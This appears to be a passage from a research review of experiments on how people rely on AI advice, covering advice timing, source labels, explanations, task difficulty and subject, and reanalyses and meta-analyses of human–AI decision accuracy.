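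Based on the reported error rates, people's first answers in the disagreement condition were right 88.3% of the time and their final answers 93.2%. When people saw the advice immediately, they were right 92.3% of the time. Advice therefore added 4 or 5 percentage points to accuracy, while its timing made a difference of about 1 point.

### Who gives the advice and what it shows

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 people, most of them students. Participants played a recruiter at a car company and checked 16 invented résumés against a list of criteria. Half the applicants were suitable. Some participants received no advice, and others saw the result of a supposed prescreening that was correct 75% of the time.

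In the first two experiments, the researchers said that the prescreening came from either a new colleague or a piece of software. In the other three, it always came from software, with or without an explanation. In two of these, the explanation was a heatmap that coloured the words the software treated as important. In the last, it was a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it fully and red if not.

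The table gives accuracy without advice, then three differences in percentage points. The effect of advice is calculated from the reported accuracies with correct and wrong advice.

| Experiment | People | Accuracy, no advice | Effect of advice | Effect of advice type | Correct minus wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, human or AI label | 370 | 68.2% | +0.8 | +3.0 (human label) | 15.1 |
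| Personnel staff, human or AI label | 242 | 68.2% | −0.7 | −1.2 (human label) | 15.5 |
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | 328 | 70.6% | +3.5 | +0.7 (explanation) | 17.3 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 143 | 72.7% | +0.6 | +0.8 (explanation) | 14.8 |
| Bars | 320 | 72.0% | +1.4 | +1.7 (explanation) | 13.9 |

Whether the advice was correct made a difference of 14 to 17 points, far more than any other factor. Overall accuracy differed significantly between people with and without advice only in the first heatmap experiment. Students did better when the advice was labelled as human, but this advantage was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for attitudes to AI and other personal factors. Personnel staff showed no such advantage.

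The bars should have made some errors easy to notice, because an applicant could have a green bar for every criterion and still get the verdict "unsuitable". Yet neither kind of explanation significantly reduced overreliance. When the advice was wrong, the explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.26, 0.75 and 1.07 in the three experiments. The 95% intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors, are about 0.94 to 1.69, 0.48 to 1.17 and 0.78 to 1.46. These intervals are compatible with a useful benefit and, in the last two experiments, with some harm. The evidence therefore counts against a large and consistent benefit, but not a modest one.

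Cecil and colleagues also randomized which résumés came with wrong advice. In most experiments with a real AI, the AI makes mistakes on particular cases, which may also be unusually hard or easy for people. With random assignment, someone who ignored the advice would be equally accurate whether it was correct or wrong, so the gap of about 15 points means the content of the advice determined roughly 15 in every 100 decisions. The advice substantially affected what people decided, even though it barely changed how often they were right.

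*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a preregistered experiment on format in which 240 people judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw an overall verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the people also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations, which made four groups of 60.

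Showing the separate verdicts raised adherence to correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% (odds ratio 1.28, 95% interval 1.08 to 1.52). It also made participants less likely to override wrong advice, which they did 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9% (odds ratio 0.75, interval 0.57 to 0.99). Final accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, with an interval of about −0.7 to 5.1 based on the spread between participants. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 3.7 points but could have missed a smaller one, so a small benefit remains possible.

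Explanations raised adherence to correct advice by a similar amount, from 69.9% to 74.6%. They reduced how often people overrode wrong advice by less, from 40.0% to 37.7%, and that change was not significant. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points (about 0 to 5.8), which passed the preregistered one-sided test. People who got both additions were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI every time.

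Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions when the verdicts agreed, but had almost no effect when they disagreed. When they agreed, people who saw them followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% without them, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement did not indicate whether the overall verdict was correct.

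This result adds to the finding in *More Isn't Always Better* that people switched more often when several AIs agreed. The AIs in that study may have agreed mainly on clear cases. Here the same cars appeared with and without the separate verdicts, so the clarity of the cases can't explain the change. The result also means that a format can have a large effect on some cases and none on others within a single task.

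### Why opposite changes in reliance can cancel out

As in Bansal and colleagues' beer and law tasks, a gain on correct advice can be offset by a loss on wrong advice. To calculate the net effect in a task with two options, let *q* be the share of advice that is correct, *a* the increase in how often people's answers match correct advice, and *b* the increase in how often they match wrong advice. Then:

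change in accuracy = *q* × *a* − (1 − *q*) × *b*

For the separate verdicts on cars, this is 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1, or about 2.2 points. The table applies the same formula to other comparisons. The last column gives the AI accuracy at which the gain and loss would cancel, assuming people's reliance stayed the same.

| Comparison | Match with correct AI answers | Match with wrong AI answers | AI accuracy | Change in accuracy | Break-even AI accuracy |
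|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, students: advice or none | +4.6 | +10.6 | 75% | +0.8 | 70% |
| Résumés, personnel staff: advice or none | +3.2 | +12.3 | 75% | −0.7 | 79% |
| Cars: separate verdicts or overall only | +4.9 | +6.1 | 75% | +2.2 | 55% |
| Cars: explanation or none | +4.7 | +2.3 | 75% | +2.9 | 33% |
| Faces: advice after disagreement or at once | +1.7 | +9.3 | 92.5% | +0.9 | 85% |

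The résumé results are close to what we would expect if people adopted advice without judging its quality. If people are right with probability *p* on their own, and they replace a random share *r* of their answers with advice that is right with probability *q*, their accuracy changes by *r* × (*q* − *p*). With *r* at 15%, *q* at 75% and *p* at 68%, the gain is about 1 percentage point, and the students in the first experiment gained 0.8. Advice had little effect on their accuracy because the adviser was only slightly more accurate than they were and they took its answer a minority of the time.

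Signal detection theory separates two reasons why reliance might change. Discrimination, written d′, is a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Response bias, written c, is their general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. To calculate them, we convert the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice into positions on a normal curve, *z*:

d′ = *z*(correct advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)

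c = −½ × [*z*(correct advice accepted) + *z*(wrong advice accepted)]

For the cars, people who saw only the overall verdict accepted 69.8% of correct advice and 58.1% of wrong advice. This gives a d′ (how well people told correct advice from wrong) of about 0.31 and a c (lower when people accept advice more readily) of about −0.36. With the separate verdicts, d′ was about 0.30 and c about −0.51, so people were more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. For explanations, d′ rose from about 0.27 to 0.35, a difference well within sampling error.

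People were selective about the advice they followed in the face-matching task. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they switched 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong. Advice changed 5.8% of all their answers from wrong to right and 0.9% from right to wrong. Their accuracy therefore rose by 4.9 percentage points, although the AI was only 4.2 points more accurate than their first answers. This would be impossible if they had adopted advice at random. They could often spot the AI's mistakes, since their first answers were right on 74% of the pairs it got wrong.

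However, showing advice only after a disagreement can't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance fell from 2.1% of decisions when advice was shown at once to 0.9% when it was shown only after a disagreement. But the second figure leaves out the 1.9% of decisions in which people had already made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no advice. If we include them, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of decisions, more than when they saw advice at once. Each person saw only three such pairs per condition, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

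Format can therefore have a sizeable effect on reliance but little effect on accuracy. In these experiments, changing the label, explanation or timing changed accuracy by about 3 points or less. Giving any advice added 4 or 5 points for faces but often hardly anything for résumés, where the correctness of the advice accounted for most of the change. The effect of correctness depends on presence, because people must see the advice and follow it for its correctness to affect their decisions. If an AI is only slightly more accurate than its users, making it more accurate would probably improve decisions more than presenting the same answers in a new way.

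### What an experiment on one task can establish

The researchers randomized the conditions or balanced their order, so they can attribute the differences in their own tasks to the advice. For example, showing separate verdicts made people judging these cars more likely to accept the overall verdict, including when it was wrong.

An experiment in which every participant does the same task can't measure how much the task affects decisions. The size of the effects of advice or its format in that experiment is therefore not evidence that the task matters more or less than the advice.

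Comparing the separate experiments doesn't show how much the task matters. People switched in 23% of disagreements about defendants and 44% of disagreements about faces. The task may explain the difference, but the researchers told the people judging defendants that their adviser was right only 68% of the time, while the people judging faces had a much more accurate adviser and a bonus for the best performers. To measure the task's effect, researchers have to change the task while keeping the adviser's accuracy, the instructions and the incentives the same.

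## Experiments that change the task

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, 216 people in Britain used AI advice in two tasks. Each person judged whether each of 20 patients had heart disease and whether the home team had won each of 20 football matches, using 12 facts about each case. They answered first, and the AI gave advice only when it disagreed with them. A correct answer earned 20 pence in both tasks. Participants got no feedback between cases and didn't know how accurate the AI was.

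People switched to the AI's answer in 53.9% of disagreements about heart disease and 37.8% of those about football. After the researchers controlled for confidence and personal characteristics, the odds of switching were about 2.7 times as high for heart disease (95% interval 2.3 to 3.3). The type of advice made less difference. The odds were about 1.3 times as high when people were told that an expert, rather than an algorithm, had chosen the AI's inputs, and the interval of 0.9 to 1.9 is consistent with no effect. However, the two tasks were about entirely different subjects, while the types of advice differed only by one line of description. The AI used the same inputs and gave the same advice whichever description people read.

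| | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 63.4% | 46.4% |
| AI answers that were right | 65% | 60% |
| Cases in which the AI disagreed | 26.8% | 35.0% |
| AI right when it disagreed | 53.0% | 69.4% |
| People switched when it disagreed | 53.9% | 37.8% |
| Final answers right after a disagreement | 50.0% | 45.6% |

People relied on the AI more in the task where its advice was less useful. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have been right in 53.0% of the disagreements about heart disease and 69.4% of those about football. Resisting the advice lowered their accuracy in these disagreements by about 3 percentage points for heart disease and 24 for football.

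Participants were also no better than chance at deciding which advice to accept. If they had switched at random, at the same rates, they would have been right 50.2% of the time for heart disease and 45.2% for football, which almost exactly matches the actual figures. The topic changed how readily they accepted advice, but they judged it equally poorly in both tasks.

### Why two subjects can't identify the cause

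The two tasks differ in more than their subject. The football task was harder for these participants than the diagnosis task, and the AI outperformed them by more on it. The researchers recruited in Britain partly because people there were likely to know something about football, so participants' familiarity with the two tasks probably differed too. A wrong diagnosis may also feel more serious than a wrong guess about a match, although the researchers argue that the risk was equal because the pay was equal.

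Some of these differences should have made people rely on the AI less for heart disease. People were more confident in their own answers there, and a person who was 10 points more confident on the 100-point scale was about 5 percentage points less likely to switch. The researchers suggest that people may have thought the AI was more competent at medicine. That would fit Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding about beliefs, but this experiment didn't measure them.

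When an experiment compares only two tasks, any difference in results between them has at least five possible causes: subject, difficulty, stakes, familiarity and the accuracy of the AI. Recruiting more people would make the estimate of the difference more precise but wouldn't show which cause produced it. A researcher needs at least six tasks to estimate the five effects separately, and more than six to check the estimates.

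Adding existing tasks may not help much either, because their features tend to occur together. Salimzadeh and colleagues found in their review that highly complex tasks generally also carried more risk and required more expertise, so comparing them with simple tasks would mix the effects of all three features. A cause is easier to find when the subject matter stays the same and only one feature changes.

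### Harder questions about the same subject

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) varied the difficulty of a task in three preregistered experiments with 1,500 people, reported in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, saw advice, and answered again. The advice was labelled as coming either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people, but was otherwise the same. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

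In the first experiment, each person saw only one label. The average weight of advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones, and 0.11 higher with the algorithm label than with the crowd label. Difficulty therefore mattered at least as much as this change in advice type, even though the subject and question stayed the same.

The label also had a larger effect on hard photographs than on easy ones. The extra weight people gave to the algorithm grew by 0.036, 0.038 and 0.037 in the three experiments. Each estimate only just passed the usual test of significance, but their average is about 0.037, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.06. This interaction is real but small, and it doesn't reverse the effect of the label. Someone who had tested only easy photographs could have predicted that the algorithm label would increase reliance on advice about hard ones, but not by how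 much.

Bogert and colleagues go too far when they attribute the algorithm's advantage in the second experiment, where everyone saw both labels, entirely to hard photographs. The estimate for easy photographs was 0.027, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.067, which does not rule out a moderate effect.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the correct number. Task difficulty changed the effect of advice quality by 0.146, about four times as much as it changed the effect of the label. So difficulty may affect how people respond to an adviser's accuracy much more than how they respond to its label.

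Earlier experiments on task difficulty gave conflicting results. Bogert and colleagues cite one in which difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms, and another in which people relied on algorithms less as the task became harder. They think their own result is more reliable because they varied difficulty more strongly and controlled for more factors. However, all three of their experiments used crowd photographs, so the results could also differ because the effect of difficulty depends on the task.

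### Tasks that seem subjective

People may also ask whether a task suits an algorithm at all. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They did so when making estimates about a picture and when forecasting a song's popularity and even romantic attraction. Researchers who were asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

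Romance appears in both sets of studies, so the subject alone can't explain why they disagree. Logg and colleagues asked for a numerical forecast, which turns out to be right or wrong. A person who wants advice about whom to date may see the question as a matter of taste. The two papers also measured different behaviour. Someone who has already received a forecast may use it, even if they wouldn't have sought advice from an algorithm.

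Castelo and colleagues also changed how objective a task seemed while keeping the subject the same. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one that added that studies show "objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date" than on the one that only mentioned the advice. This suggests that how objective a task seems matters apart from its subject. But the advertisement with the added text also claimed that the method worked, which could have attracted clicks by itself, and people who clicked were interested in the advice but may not have been willing to follow it.

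Other evidence fits the idea that people match the adviser to the skill they think a task needs. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, describe an experiment in which people preferred a human adviser to name the emotion in a photograph and an AI to do sums. They add that some recent AI systems can recognise subtle emotional expressions. The preference for human advisers on emotion, measured in 2019, may weaken as people learn this.

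A newer paper, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, which differs from earlier results. They were judging answers they could read, whereas people choosing an adviser have to guess how good the advice will be. A belief that algorithms are bad at subjective tasks may therefore affect whom people consult more than how they use the advice.

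Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between the algorithm's and another person's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Two studies of the same task can therefore produce different results because one used experts or offered people a different choice.

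### More information and less certainty

A task can be hard because it involves a lot of information or because the information is uncertain. Salimzadeh and colleagues separate three sources of complexity: the number of pieces of information a person needs, the number of steps, and how much either changes over time. More complexity could make people rely more on the AI because they need more help, or because its mistakes are harder to notice.

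Earlier experiments on task complexity have had mixed results. In one, people working with an AI did worse when they were shown more facts. In another, more facts made it harder for people to detect the AI's errors. A third found that complexity had no effect on performance, apparently because people learned as they went.

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) varied the task's complexity and uncertainty separately. They asked 256 people, working in pairs, to choose the most efficient of ten routes for each of three trips. Some pairs had to consider four constraints, such as fares and travel time, and others eight. Some got exact values, while others got ranges or probabilities for things like traffic and weather. Each person chose a route alone and discussed it with their partner. The pair then saw the AI's suggestion and agreed on a final answer. The AI was right about two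 of the three trips in every condition.

| | Four constraints | Eight constraints | Exact values | Uncertain values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right (individuals) | 76% | 55% | 87% | 45% |
| Final answers right (pairs) | 79% | 62% | 91% | 51% |
| Final answers matching the AI | 56% | 51% | 65% | 43% |

Uncertainty significantly reduced agreement with the AI, by 22 percentage points, while complexity reduced it by 5, which was not significant. Raw agreement falls when people are right less often on their own, so the 22-point drop does not necessarily mean that uncertainty makes people reject advice.

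If people had kept their first answers and been equally likely to be right on every trip, they would have matched the AI's correct suggestions on about 58% of trips with exact values and 30% with uncertain ones, a fall of 28 points. The same calculation for complexity gives a fall from 51% to 37%, or 14 points. Actual agreement fell by less in both cases. If anything, people may have relied on the AI more when the task was harder, as in the crowd experiments. The calculation can't establish whether they did, because it leaves out cases where a person and the AI chose the same wrong route.

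Pairs improved on their members' first answers by 7 points on trips with eight constraints and by 3 points on trips with four. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju credit this partly to the AI, whose advice gave pairs something to discuss. But pairs also talked to each other between the first and final answers, and no group worked without AI, so the extra improvement on complex trips could have come from the partner.

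### When mistakes on one task affect another

The comparisons so far assume that people judge the AI separately on each task. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested that assumption with 611 people. Participants played a farmer and used the hours of sunshine, temperature and wind speed to predict how much water two made-up crops needed. For one crop, they got a hint that temperature made no difference and wind mattered a lot. For the other, they had to work out the rule from examples.

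People first saw 20 rounds of the AI's predictions with the correct answers, then practised for 10 rounds with feedback. In the 10 rounds that counted for payment, they made their own prediction for each crop and decided whether to replace it with the AI's. They couldn't see the AI's prediction before deciding, so this is delegation, not advice as this report defines it.

In some conditions, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. In others, it predicted only one crop that well and made large mistakes on the other. If people judged the AI separately on each task, its mistakes on one crop wouldn't affect how often they delegated predictions for the other to it.

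The researchers tested this in two environments. In one, random variation slightly changed the amount of water needed in every round. In the other, random variation was rare but large. The table shows how often people delegated a crop to the AI for which it always performed as well as possible.

| | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, frequent small variation | 46% | 35% |
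| Easy crop, rare large variation | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, frequent small variation | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, rare large variation | 71% | 82% |

The AI's mistakes on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy one by 11 points in both environments. Its mistakes on the easy crop had no significant effect on delegation of the hard one in the first environment, but increased it by 11 points in the second. Erlei and colleagues had not expected this increase. The increase is unlikely to be only noise, because the effects on the hard crop in the two environments differ by 16 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 28 calculated from the reported test statistics. One possible reason is that the AI's good record on the hard crop stood out more when its record on the easy crop was bad.

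This complicates any experiment that gives one person several tasks. If an AI's mistakes in one task make people trust it less in another, the two tasks will seem more alike than they are. They will seem more different if people contrast the AI's record in one task with its record in the other. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, everyone did both tasks. They got no feedback, which limited what they could learn about the AI's mistakes, but they could see that it disagreed with them more often about football. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, each person made ten of the 30 decisions, so their experience with the chatbot in one decision could have affected the next.

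Researchers can avoid the problem by giving each person one task, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, but then they have to compare different people. They can also give everyone several tasks in random order and check whether the results hold in the first task alone. Neither solution is ideal for studying an assistant that people use for many things. Someone who finds that a language model made up a legal case may stop asking it about recipes, and an experiment with a single task can't detect that.

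Both tasks in Erlei and colleagues' study involved watering crops, and people may have considered only whether the AI was good at predicting water needs. The researchers point out that the effect could be weaker between tasks that have less in common, such as reading images and assessing mental health. The size of the effect for other pairs of tasks is unknown.

The experiment also shows how much delegation can differ between two tasks on the same subject. When the AI was equally good at both crops, people delegated the hard one more often, by 32 points in one environment and 19 in the other. Both gaps are larger than the 16-point difference in switching between the heart disease and football tasks, although switching and delegating are different decisions. The subject can't explain the gaps between the crops, but the hint, the crops' different rules and the AI's larger advantage over people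 on the hard crop all could.

### Medicine and academic advising

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared ultrasound scanning with academic advising while trying to keep the situation similar. In a new study, 166 people imagined they were having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and watched a video of a technician carrying it out. The technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked with an AI that monitored the scan automatically. In half of the videos, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them. The scan always succeeded. The researchers combined the results with earlier data from 157 people who had dealt with an academic adviser under the same three arrangements.

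In medicine, automatic monitoring raised ratings of the technician's expertise from 4.6 without AI to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. In academic advising, the adviser's rating was 5.9 without AI and 5.7 with automatic monitoring. The effect differed between the two fields by about 1.25 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.9.

The researchers found a reliable difference of this kind in only one of the eight shared ratings, expertise. Mistakes lowered all eight, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between medicine and advising. Kim and colleagues say this reaction to mistakes carries over comparatively well between the two fields, but note that they haven't shown the two drops are equal.

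The study is only indirect evidence about AI advice, because it measured ratings and intentions to use the expert again, and participants never made a decision with the AI's help. The advising study also used an interactive interface, while the medical study used a short video and a separate group of people. The difference in ratings of expertise could therefore come from the presentation, the stakes or what people expect of each profession. Kim and colleagues don't claim that the stakes caused the difference.

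### Separating the subject from its features

Experiments that keep the subject the same show that categories such as "medicine" or "travel" are too broad to predict reliance. People gave more weight to advice about hard photographs than easy ones, and delegated decisions about one crop far more often than another. So some differences between subjects probably come from features such as difficulty, and finding more reliance in one medical task than in one sports task doesn't show how people treat medicine and sport in general.

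The subject of the task may also have had an effect of its own in these experiments. People relied on advice more for heart disease, even though they were more confident on that task and the advice was less useful. Differences in difficulty and AI accuracy should have led to less reliance, so something else about the medical task must have increased it.

A cleaner test would give two groups the same numbers and the same hidden rule, but tell one group that the numbers describe crops and the other that they describe patients. Difficulty, pay and the AI's accuracy would be equal, so any difference in reliance would have to come from the description, including the beliefs and sense of risk it brings to mind. If those beliefs explained the whole difference, a researcher could predict reliance in a new subject area by asking people about their beliefs, without repeating the experiment.

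Stakes are harder to vary than difficulty. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no clear effect when they paid people for correct predictions about defendants, but a small bonus is very different from responsibility for someone's freedom or health. None of the experiments here changed the real consequences of a decision while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether high stakes explain differences between subject areas.

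Bogert and colleagues varied both the label and the difficulty of the questions, and found that the label's effect kept the same direction on harder questions. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju gave every pair the same type of advice, so we can't tell from their results whether a format that helps with simple trips would also help with complex ones.

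## Reanalyses and meta-analyses across many studies

Most of the experiments described so far cover one to three tasks. Researchers can compare more tasks by combining data from separate experiments, either reanalysing the individual decisions or averaging published results in a meta-analysis.

### People with AI advice in ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 41,809 decisions from ten datasets on diagnosis, review sentiment, deception, misinformation and rearrest. People rejected most of the advice that contradicted them. They adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was correct and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right.

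The AI was right in 77% of cases. The reported estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong, for an average gain of about 3 points.

Berger and colleagues also calculated discrimination (d′), which is how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and response bias (c), which is their general tendency to reject advice. On average, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. They were slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to adopt, and they tended to reject it.

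By contrast, c was negative in the experiment on used-car prices. But that calculation counted every case, even those where people would have agreed with the AI anyway, while Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements, so the difference in sign isn't evidence that people are more open to advice about cars.

Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) differed markedly between datasets. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake had low discrimination and took too little advice from an AI that was far more accurate than they were. People judging the sentiment of book reviews had a response bias close to zero, so they were about as willing to accept advice as to reject it. In the six datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in d′ or c between people who were good at the task and people who were bad at it, even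 though the weaker participants had more to gain from accepting advice.

The advice and the experimental design varied between datasets along with the task, so the task alone may not explain the differences between them. The last column of the table shows how often an unaided person's answer differed from the AI's.

| Dataset | Participants | What the AI showed | AI accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
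| Beer reviews | crowdworkers | answer and confidence | 84% | 30% |
| Book reviews | crowdworkers | answer and confidence | 84% | 22% |
| Fake hotel reviews | crowdworkers | answer | 87% | 49% |
| News headlines | American public | a written fact-check by ChatGPT | 52% | 48% |
| Rearrest | crowdworkers | prediction of a risk tool | 67% | 38% |
| Deepfake videos | online participants | probability | 78% | 42% |
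| Skin cancer, first dataset | dermatologists | estimate of malignancy | 83% | 35% |
| Skin cancer, second dataset | dermatologists | diagnosis and the AI's error rates | 80% | 33% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | endoscopists | type of lesion | 79% | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | endoscopists | type of lesion | 79% | 25% |

These ten datasets can't fully separate the effect of the task from the effect of the advice type. People judging headlines saw a paragraph of text as advice, for example, while people judging deepfakes saw a probability. The two skin-cancer datasets share a subject, but the researchers presented the advice differently. The timing of the advice also varied. People saw it together with each beer or book review, whereas the endoscopists judged video clips alone and then judged the same clips with advice at least two weeks later.

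The adoption rates are also not fully comparable, because Berger and colleagues measured them in two ways. In six datasets, they could see whether a person changed their answer. In the other four (beer, books, hotels and headlines), different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers inferred adoption from the difference between the groups on each case. They counted impossible values, such as negative rates, as zero. Only five unaided people had judged each hotel review, so chance could affect these estimates a lot.

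The researchers also counted uncertain answers as wrong advice. These included ChatGPT's answers on 65% of the true headlines and cases where the colonoscopy AI couldn't classify a lesion. People can keep a correct answer more easily when the AI is uncertain than when it firmly contradicts them, so the 80% average may overstate how well they resist wrong advice.

### Sixteen groups with explanations or extra information

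Four of the datasets included a total of 16 further groups, who made another 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues classed all 16 as explanation conditions and found no clear overall pattern in how explanations affected discrimination or people's willingness to accept advice.

But the 16 conditions differed considerably. Three of the hotel groups saw an explanation without the AI's answer, and another saw the answer with a statement of the AI's accuracy. Because the researchers compared every group with the same benchmark, subtracting one group's difference from another's gives the approximate difference in accuracy between their formats. The table compares each format with showing the AI's answer without an explanation.

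| Task | Format | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 points |
| Book reviews | four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 point |
| Skin cancer | explanation in words and images | +1 point |
| Hotel reviews | answer with the AI's accuracy | +13 points |
| Hotel reviews | answer with heatmap | +11 points |
| Hotel reviews | answer with similar examples | +8 points |
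| Hotel reviews | answer with random heatmap | +7 points |
| Hotel reviews | three kinds of explanation without the answer | −7 to −4 points |

Each hotel figure is uncertain by about 5 points either way, but the range is far wider than in the other tasks. A researcher would conclude that format matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether they had studied only hotel reviews or only book reviews.

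The random heatmap contained no useful information about whether a review was fake, yet people who saw it were more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. It probably helped just by making them follow the AI, which was far better at this task than they were. There was no such advantage for book reviews, because people were already slightly more accurate than the AI.

### How the same use of advice produces different gains

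The formula that Berger and colleagues give for accuracy with advice makes this precise. Let *p* be people's accuracy alone and *q* the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, let *h* be the share of correct advice that people adopt and *f* the share of wrong advice that they adopt. Then:

accuracy with advice = *p* × *q* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *h*

The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person adopts its advice. The formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and that people and the AI make their mistakes independently. Subtracting *p* gives the gain from advice:

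gain = (1 − *p*) × *q* × *h* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *f*

The table applies the average rates across the ten datasets, with *h* at 34% and *f* at 20%, to two of the tasks.

| | Book reviews | Fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 88% | 51% |
| AI alone | 84% | 87% |
| Person wrong, AI right | 10.1% of cases | 42.6% of cases |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14.1% of cases | 6.6% of cases |
| Gain from correct advice | 3.4 points | 14.5 points |
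| Loss from wrong advice | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Net gain | 0.6 points | 13.2 points |
| Accuracy with advice | 88.6% | 64.2% |

People respond to advice the same way in both columns, but the advice is worth over 20 times as much for hotel reviews. Most of that difference comes from how often the AI is right when the person is wrong. The assumption of independent mistakes is reasonable here, because it predicts disagreement on 24% of book reviews and 49% of hotel reviews, close to the actual 22% and 49%. The average rates are only an illustration, because people's actual use of advice differed between the two tasks.

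Suppose a new format makes people more willing to adopt all advice, right or wrong, so that *h* and *f* each rise by 20 percentage points in both tasks. By the same formula, accuracy then changes by 0.2 × (*q* − *p*), which is a gain of 7.2 points for hotel reviews and a loss of 0.8 points for book reviews. A designer who knows *p* and *q* for a new task can predict without another experiment whether accuracy will rise or fall, provided that the format has the same effect on reliance there.

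### Misleading advice about art and skin

Reliance also differs between tasks. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* compares 244 people who judged art with 223 dermatology professionals who judged skin conditions. Everyone made 24 judgements, and the AI was wrong on five of them.

On those five cases, the two groups started out almost equally accurate, with 51.2% of first answers right for art and 51.0% for dermatology. After the wrong advice, accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points for art (95% interval 14.3 to 20.2) and by 7.1 points for dermatology (5.3 to 9.0). The difference between the two drops is about 10 points (interval roughly 7 to 14), so chance is an unlikely explanation, and different starting accuracy on those cases can't explain it either.

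The dermatology group's caution also led them to resist correct advice. Neither group was more willing to adopt correct advice than wrong advice (10% and 15% for dermatology, 31% and 33% for art). In signal detection terms, the groups differed mainly in response bias, and neither usefully discriminated between correct and wrong advice. Among the people judging art, those who did better on the five misleading cases tended to do worse on the other 19, where the AI was right.

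The participants changed along with the task, so the comparison doesn't show that medicine makes people cautious. The people judging art were 30 years old on average, while the dermatology participants averaged 44 and had more than 15 years of experience. To separate the effect of profession from that of subject, researchers would have to give the skin task to laypeople or the art task to experts.

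The same paper reanalyses a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, in which three levels of complexity and two kinds of uncertainty gave six versions of the task. When the AI was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the versions, but the accuracy of people's first answers varied almost as much, so final accuracy alone would greatly exaggerate how differently people responded to the advice. On average, wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, and the effect of complexity was no longer significant once the analysis took first answers into account.

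### Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

A meta-analysis puts results from different experiments on a common scale, in this case Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from an AI. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find new papers, read them and extract the results. It covers only generative AI and had reached 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The two sets of studies hardly overlap,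 so the second is a fairly independent test of the first.
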